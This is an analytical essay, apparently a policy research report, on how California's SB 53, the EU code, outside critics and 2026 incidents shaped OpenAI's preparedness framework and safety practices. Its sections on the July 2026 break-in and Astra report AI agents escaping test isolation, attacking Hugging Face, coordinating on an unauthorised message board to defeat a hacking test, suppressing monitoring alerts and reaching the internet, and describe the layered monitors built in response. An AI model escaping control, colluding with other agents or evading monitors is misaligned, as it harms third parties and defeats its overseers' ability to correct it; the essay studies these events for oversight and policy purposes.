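OpenAI published the 20-page Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 because of these rules. OpenAI wrote that the document serves as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of a fuller framework under the EU code.

The influence of law on this document is as well documented as any other cause of change at OpenAI, and the wording confirms it. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and SB 53 lists the same four crimes. OpenAI's four risk categories are also the same as those in the European code.

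It is less clear how much OpenAI changed beyond the document. The new framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. An attack that could kill 200 people meets only the new definition. However, OpenAI assesses models against three "risk tiers", and for biology and cybersecurity the upper two repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model that was below High in biology is therefore still below Tier 2, despite the much broader definition of harm.

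The tiers for loss of control are a more substantial addition. A model reaches Tier 2 if it does sustained, complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that read its reasoning. At Tier 3 it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping control. The Preparedness Framework had listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research topics, without such tiers. OpenAI called most of the new tiers "exploratory", so it may revise them substantially.

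SB 53 may also make the causes of future changes easier to trace, since OpenAI has to publicly justify each material revision to the framework it designated under the law. But OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as a separate policy that goes beyond legal requirements, so it may not consider itself bound to justify changes to it.

### Persuasion leaves and manipulation arrives

Law and criticism can be compared more directly in the case of persuasion. Critics wanted OpenAI to keep persuasion in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI refused. A European code later required the company to address a similar risk.

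When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, it argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would enforce its usage rules and keep investigating influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It also mentioned its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

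Goldman and Kahn gathered reactions the next day. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools for dealing with AI-manipulated content, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and people in authoritarian states. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

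The objections did not bring the category back. Thirteen months later, "harmful manipulation" appeared in the Frontier Governance Framework.

| Question | Persuasion, 2023 | After its removal, 2025 | Harmful manipulation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did it cover? | A model's ability to change people's minds | Political manipulation and influence operations | Strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference |
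| Were there graded levels? | Low to critical | No | No |
| How did OpenAI address it? | Tests before release | Usage rules, research and investigation of misuse | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Could it stop a release? | Yes, if the score stayed above medium | Not under the framework | In principle, but OpenAI set no level |

OpenAI almost certainly added the manipulation category because of the European code. The company used the code's exact term and said it wrote the document partly to meet the code. SB 53 cannot be the reason, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes manipulation.

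But the new category restores little of what the critics had lost. Under the 2023 category, OpenAI measured what a model could do, whereas the 2026 one is mostly about what people do with it. Suppose a new model could change voters' minds far more effectively than any human campaigner. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have tested for this and might have had to hold the model back. Under the 2026 framework, it could release the model and watch for campaigns that misuse it, much as it said in April 2025 that it would. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, and it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories.

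OpenAI wrote that monitoring may suit manipulation better than evaluations before deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the code. Samwald and colleagues make model evaluations part of the analysis of every risk that a company identifies, and a company must always identify manipulation. OpenAI's full European framework may contain tests that the public summary omits. If it doesn't, OpenAI has adopted the code's category of manipulation but left out evaluations, one of the main duties that come with it.

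Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried because they thought the latest draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. If they had read it correctly, OpenAI dropped persuasion when Europe seemed unlikely to require tests for it. The final code required signatories to assess harmful manipulation. The politicians' complaint may have helped to keep that requirement in the code, in which case critics of the draft influenced OpenAI through the code, but there is no record of this.

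Law therefore achieved more than criticism did here, though much less than the critics wanted. It got the subject into an official document but did not bring back the published levels or the tests before release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous requirement

When OpenAI failed to publish GPT-4o's scorecard in 2024, critics could only complain that it had broken a promise, but by February 2026 they could allege a breach of the law.

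Early that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

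The dispute is about how to read a table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cyber capability, one column requires strong safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The column beside it describes the danger that a model that could also act alone for long periods might get around OpenAI's monitoring or escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which OpenAI tests it. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card.

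Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the requirement didn't look ambiguous to him. His reading is the better one because the requirement contains no exception. OpenAI's reading has some basis in the requirement's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to defeat its monitors. But OpenAI could have written the exception into the framework beforehand, and instead explained it in a document released with the model.

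OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also weak. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated the ability as absent without a definitive test, even though it had been cautious about cybersecurity and treated the model as High without definitive evidence.

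An honest misunderstanding might not protect OpenAI. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements, but the exemption does not extend to the duty to follow the framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI had not revised the disputed wording.

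The allegation made OpenAI publicly defend its reading of a single table, which earlier complaints about the framework had seldom done. It is harder to show that the allegation changed how OpenAI protects its models. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53's minimum as adopting a plan of one's choice, changing it as needed, and neither violating it nor lying about it. The law could even weaken those protections, because a company that fears violations can reduce them by promising less as well as by keeping its promises.

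### Missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second allegation in September 2026, this time based on the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

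OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to the assessments it had published under the Preparedness Framework. This answer is fairly good for biology and cybersecurity, where the two scales nearly match. A reader who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The answer is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category and SB 53 requires a summary of a company's assessments under its official framework.

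Forlini's article describes tiers for all four categories, but OpenAI never defined any for manipulation, so it had none to publish. The manipulation category is the vaguest part of the document and also the hardest to violate.

The complaint shows how the law can help a small group with no access to OpenAI. The Midas Project only had to compare two public documents. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. That request took expertise and far more work, and OpenAI could decline it without breaking any rule.

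### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and the company's assurances about safety. SB 53 had been of limited use after the break-in. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a mandatory report. Most incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

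Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both are much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". On this theory, a safety promise can create legal risk even if no AI law required the promise.

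The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Eighty by each defendant would cost $400,000 in all, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a million each would cost $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the money because they could impose the kind of fixed rule that OpenAI has so far declined to adopt.

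OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California's suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said in its defence that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

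The state can use subpoenas to obtain information that critics can't. Attorney General Bonta's office served one on 30 September, and OpenAI then acknowledged more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, according to the complaint. Bonta still accused the company of withholding details and of answering largely with public information and redacted messages. Critics also contributed to the case, since the complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a catastrophic loss of control.

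The suit could also discourage openness. Boone reported that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Voluntarily publishing such findings gives prosecutors evidence. SB 53's reporting requirements reduce this problem only where they apply, and they did not apply to the break-in.

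It is too early for the lawsuit to have changed much. OpenAI announced its embedded assessments the same day as the lawsuit, but Altman had already promised them in September. Bonta's office also announced its investigation that month, so the investigation may have added pressure, although nothing connects it to the promise.

### The critics who sponsored the law

If critics helped create these laws, they deserve some credit for what the laws achieved. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three organisations as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In April 2025, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project complained that GPT-4.1 came without a safety report. By the end of September, his organisation had helped pass a law requiring such a report with every new frontier model above the computing limit. Four months later, Encode's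 general counsel was using the same law against OpenAI.

In Europe, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. METR also influenced OpenAI, which wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that its approach draws on METR's original proposal for such policies. This is unusually specific credit to an outside organisation, though METR offered the proposal as a design, not as a criticism of OpenAI.

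For SB 53, both steps of the indirect route are therefore documented. Advocacy groups sponsored the law, and OpenAI wrote a new framework to comply with it. The law might have passed without those groups, however. Wiener based the July 2025 expansion on recommendations from an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, and the Legislature also drew on what companies were already doing. A link between Woodside's complaint about GPT-4.1 and the reporting duty is plausible but unproven, and his organisation might have wanted the duty anyway.

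The companies influenced the law too. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener, SB 1047, in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry then weakened SB 53 as well. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Ziosi and her co-authors nevertheless credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

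OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

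## Incidents, commercial pressure and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has usually explained changes to its preparedness practice by pointing to its own models. In 2025 it said its models were becoming dangerous enough to need a new policy. In 2026 one model broke into another company's systems, and a different model reached the Critical threshold. Critics had asked for some of what OpenAI did next, but the company had strong reasons to act even without their criticism.

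### The four reasons for the 2025 version

The first reason was that OpenAI was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a risk of severe harm. This is enough to explain why it wanted a Safeguards Report. It also explains why OpenAI decided to cover powerful agents that only its staff use, since an agent can do damage without being released to customers.

OpenAI was also releasing models more often. Reasoning models can improve without much extra training, so the 2023 rule of testing again whenever computing power doubled had become a poorer guide to when a model needs testing. In 2025 OpenAI switched to testing releases that had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and relied on automated tests to keep up with the faster releases. OpenAI's stated reasoning explains both changes well, but the company decides how often it releases models, so its need for faster tests came partly from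 its commercial plans.

The third reason, a crowded field, explains the least. OpenAI mostly used it to argue for sharing ideas, although in its announcement the company also described the competitor clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

The last reason, experience, explains many of the remaining changes. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its preparedness work. It split up the autonomy category because different tests measure each part, and it stopped setting thresholds for nuclear risks because it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

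These explanations fit most of the new text, but they are broad enough to fit almost any revision. For example, faster releases could explain why OpenAI dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models, but OpenAI never gave that reason.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that OpenAI published the new version around noon, shortly after the outlet had asked the company for comment. The request might have affected the hour of publication, but OpenAI could not have written a 21-page policy that morning in response.

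### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on internal systems, with safeguards reduced to see everything the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noted in its October policy paper that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

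METR investigated independently and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, to work out how to get past a hacking test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that OpenAI had confirmed METR's count of the attackers.

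OpenAI had missed chances to prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

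The break-in also exposed a weakness in the 2025 framework, which covers safeguards for releases far more than safeguards for tests. Testing for dangerous capability is one of the more dangerous things OpenAI does with a model, because it uses models that rarely refuse. In its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

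### Astra and the pauses

OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before resuming it. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and OpenAI rewards its successes.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the break-in. It announced the finding the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

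OpenAI connects several of the measures with one event or the other, including in its later post on Astra, though people often describe the pauses as a single response to both.

| Measure | Date | Event that OpenAI connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop to some uses of frontier models in research | July | Break-in |
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | July or early August | Break-in |
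| Pause of Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | Astra finding |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools | 7 August | Astra finding |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both, in general terms |
| Plan to revise the framework | 18 August | Mainly the progress of upcoming models |

The dates support this division. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The Critical threshold therefore did not trigger the pause, and the break-in very probably did.

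In the new monitoring, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

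OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical four days later. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built a working attack from them. In the post announcing the designation, OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation and 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

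A second pause followed almost at once. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

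If this counted as a top-priority alert, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing it or pausing the work. Still, OpenAI's monitors caught the problem the same day, whereas the July attack went on for six days. The company also stopped its most advanced work this time, over a much smaller failure than the one in July.

### A gap that OpenAI had already admitted

In April 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. He covered this in one sentence and a parenthesis because OpenAI openly admitted it. The company was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified the safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

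The update did not come in time. When OpenAI designated Astra, it linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework, so it was applying a policy with no Critical standard. OpenAI had written "we expect", which is weaker than a promise, but the passage gave readers good reason to think the rules would exist before the model did.

OpenAI did not fully halt development either. It told Axios that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework required this, but the framework uses the word "halt". By 18 August, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements and were continuing, while a significant amount of other work remained paused.

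In OpenAI's defence, the duty to halt arguably begins when a model actually is Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might be. By 1 September, when it designated Astra Critical, it had set new requirements. OpenAI could also argue that the stricter controls of 7 August were the missing specification, so only work that fell short of them had to stop.

The first defence fits poorly with OpenAI's earlier conduct. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. The same approach would have meant treating Astra as Critical from 7 August. The second defence is stronger, but on 7 August OpenAI was still "implementing" the controls, and it later wrote that it had defined its requirements over several weeks. It was specifying the safeguards while it developed the model, which the halt should have prevented.

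OpenAI has since said that safeguards for a Critical cyber model must "robustly prevent" attackers from using it against well-protected systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These are goals rather than a standard, because OpenAI did not say how often the safeguards may fail. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the missing level of assurance therefore applies to Critical models as well as High ones.

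The evidence that his criticism led OpenAI to write these requirements is very weak. OpenAI left the gap open for almost sixteen months after he mentioned it, then filled part of it within weeks of the break-in and the Astra finding. It had planned to wait until it needed the safeguards, and that plan had some merit because it is hard to design protection for a model that nobody has built.

### Two warnings that fit the events better

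The missing Critical safeguards would probably not have prevented the break-in. The main model involved was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and OpenAI had rules for High models.

Stein-Perlman's fear that models would undermine OpenAI's safeguards came closer to what happened. He also feared that this would be hard to notice and that the company had no real plan for it. OpenAI had listed the danger as a research topic. Fifteen months later, its agents got around their controls and coordinated on a hidden message board while nobody was monitoring the main model.

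He also doubted that OpenAI could establish a model's good intentions by watching how it behaves in tests, because a model could misbehave too rarely for the tests to catch it. Much of OpenAI's new evidence about Astra comes from such tests. OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in the test that led to the break-in, giving a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

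This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI did not give in its post. A model that attacks in 1 per cent of tests has about a 5 per cent chance of not attacking in 300 tests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If OpenAI ran 300, it could be fairly confident that Astra's rate in those conditions was below 1 per cent. With 700 agents running at once, a rate of 1 per cent would still mean about seven attacks. The calculation also assumes that Astra behaves in real work as it does in tests, and Stein-Perlman objects that it might not.

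OpenAI's additional monitoring is a partial answer, because it can catch an attack that never appeared in testing. The break-in is enough to explain why OpenAI introduced the monitoring, and no record connects it with his post.

### New practices without a new framework

On 18 November OpenAI published its fullest account of how it manages risk from training to release. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

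During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Once employees use a model in their ordinary work, the model may read internal messages and source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on automated filters, though it still monitors everything the model does. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts.

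The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety failure, and if people disagree about publishing it, the group now has the power to decide, not just advise. This is much less than the veto over releases that Mowshowitz wanted.

The promised revision of the framework had not appeared by early December 2026. In September, OpenAI was drafting rules for safety documentation but did not say whether the revision would include them. The delay is partly justified, because OpenAI was still finding faults in its new controls in late September, and a policy written in August would already have needed correcting. But it is unclear whether employees can use their formal reporting route for violations of a practice that OpenAI has only described on its website.

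The rewrite can largely be explained without outside criticism. OpenAI had expected since April 2025 to revise the text before a model became Critical. Axios reported that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had imagined mostly in 2023. The break-in added urgency, but Astra would have made a revision necessary anyway.

### The preparedness team and the stock listing

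Other events of 2026 suggest that OpenAI's commitment to preparedness was weakening. According to the disputed Financial Times report, the preparedness team ended in late July, weeks after the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team was responsible for all of preparedness anymore.

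The newspaper did not withdraw its report after OpenAI denied it, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest, since both describe separate leaders for each subject. They differ on whether this still counts as a team.

Dividing the work by subject could work well, since specialists in biology and hacking need different skills, but it could also leave gaps between subjects. The break-in involved hacking ability, misaligned behaviour and weak internal security at once, which is an argument for having one group look at everything. If the report is right about the date, OpenAI reorganised the work about a week before it found that Astra might be Critical.

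A stock market listing could make OpenAI either more or less cautious. Faster releases bring in revenue, and a team that can recommend delays is an obstacle to them. But investors also dislike lawsuits, and another break-in could be far more expensive than a pause. OpenAI accepted commercial costs when it delayed Astra's release, limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and added checks that it warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also wanted competitors to face similar limits, which would make its own restraint less costly. In a September policy statement, it called for international standards on when AI development should slow or stop.

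In October 2026, the news outlet Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". His resignation is evidence against OpenAI from someone in a good position to judge. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Both could be right, since a company can add monitors and pause training while its staff still find it hard to raise objections. Robinson's public criticism came too late to have caused the measures of July and August. But it makes those measures harder to read as proof that OpenAI had come to agree with its critics, because a company frightened by a break-in would have taken many of the same steps.

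### Was the scrutiny a separate cause?

Officials put pressure on OpenAI soon after the break-in became public. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) described US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after incidents at several companies. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details, and on 24 August Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California's investigation and lawsuit came later.

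This wave of scrutiny probably would not have happened without the incidents, so it makes little sense to count it as an independent cause. The break-in may still have changed OpenAI through that scrutiny. Engineers can learn from a break-in that their controls don't work, and outsiders can respond to it by demanding changes that the engineers would not have made.

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI's chance of letting outside assessors work inside the company in a given year is 10 per cent without a break-in, 30 per cent after a secret break-in and 70 per cent after a public one. A public break-in then raises the chance by 60 percentage points, 40 of them through publicity and scrutiny. If the chance after a secret break-in were 65 per cent instead, publicity and scrutiny would account for only 5 of the 60 points. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done after a secret break-in, because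 the actual one became public.

The warning signs that OpenAI missed are the closest thing to a secret incident. OpenAI did not respond adequately while they stayed inside the company, much as testers' doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 changed nothing until users complained. But the earlier signs were also less serious than the break-in, so OpenAI may have acted in July because of the damage rather than the public attention. The September pause is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training over a limited failure, either because it had learned from July to take such failures seriously or because prosecutors and journalists were by then watching closely.

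OpenAI cut off the riskiest research work immediately after the break-in and began the two-week pause by early August, so scrutiny from the states probably had little to do with either. The Alabama subpoena cannot have prompted the technical report of 26 August, because OpenAI had already promised it on 18 August, but the attorneys general may have influenced how much OpenAI put in it.

Scrutiny better explains the changes that let outsiders see more. Isolating a training system protects OpenAI whether or not anyone knows about it, but the company gains much less from publishing its failures or from the embedded assessments unless outsiders doubt its word. The policy on disclosing safety failures also matches a request from April 2025, when Stein-Perlman asked OpenAI to report incidents and share its track record, noting that it had previously declined to share security incidents. Requests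 like his plausibly influenced the policy, but OpenAI did not visibly act on them until it had an incident it could not keep private.
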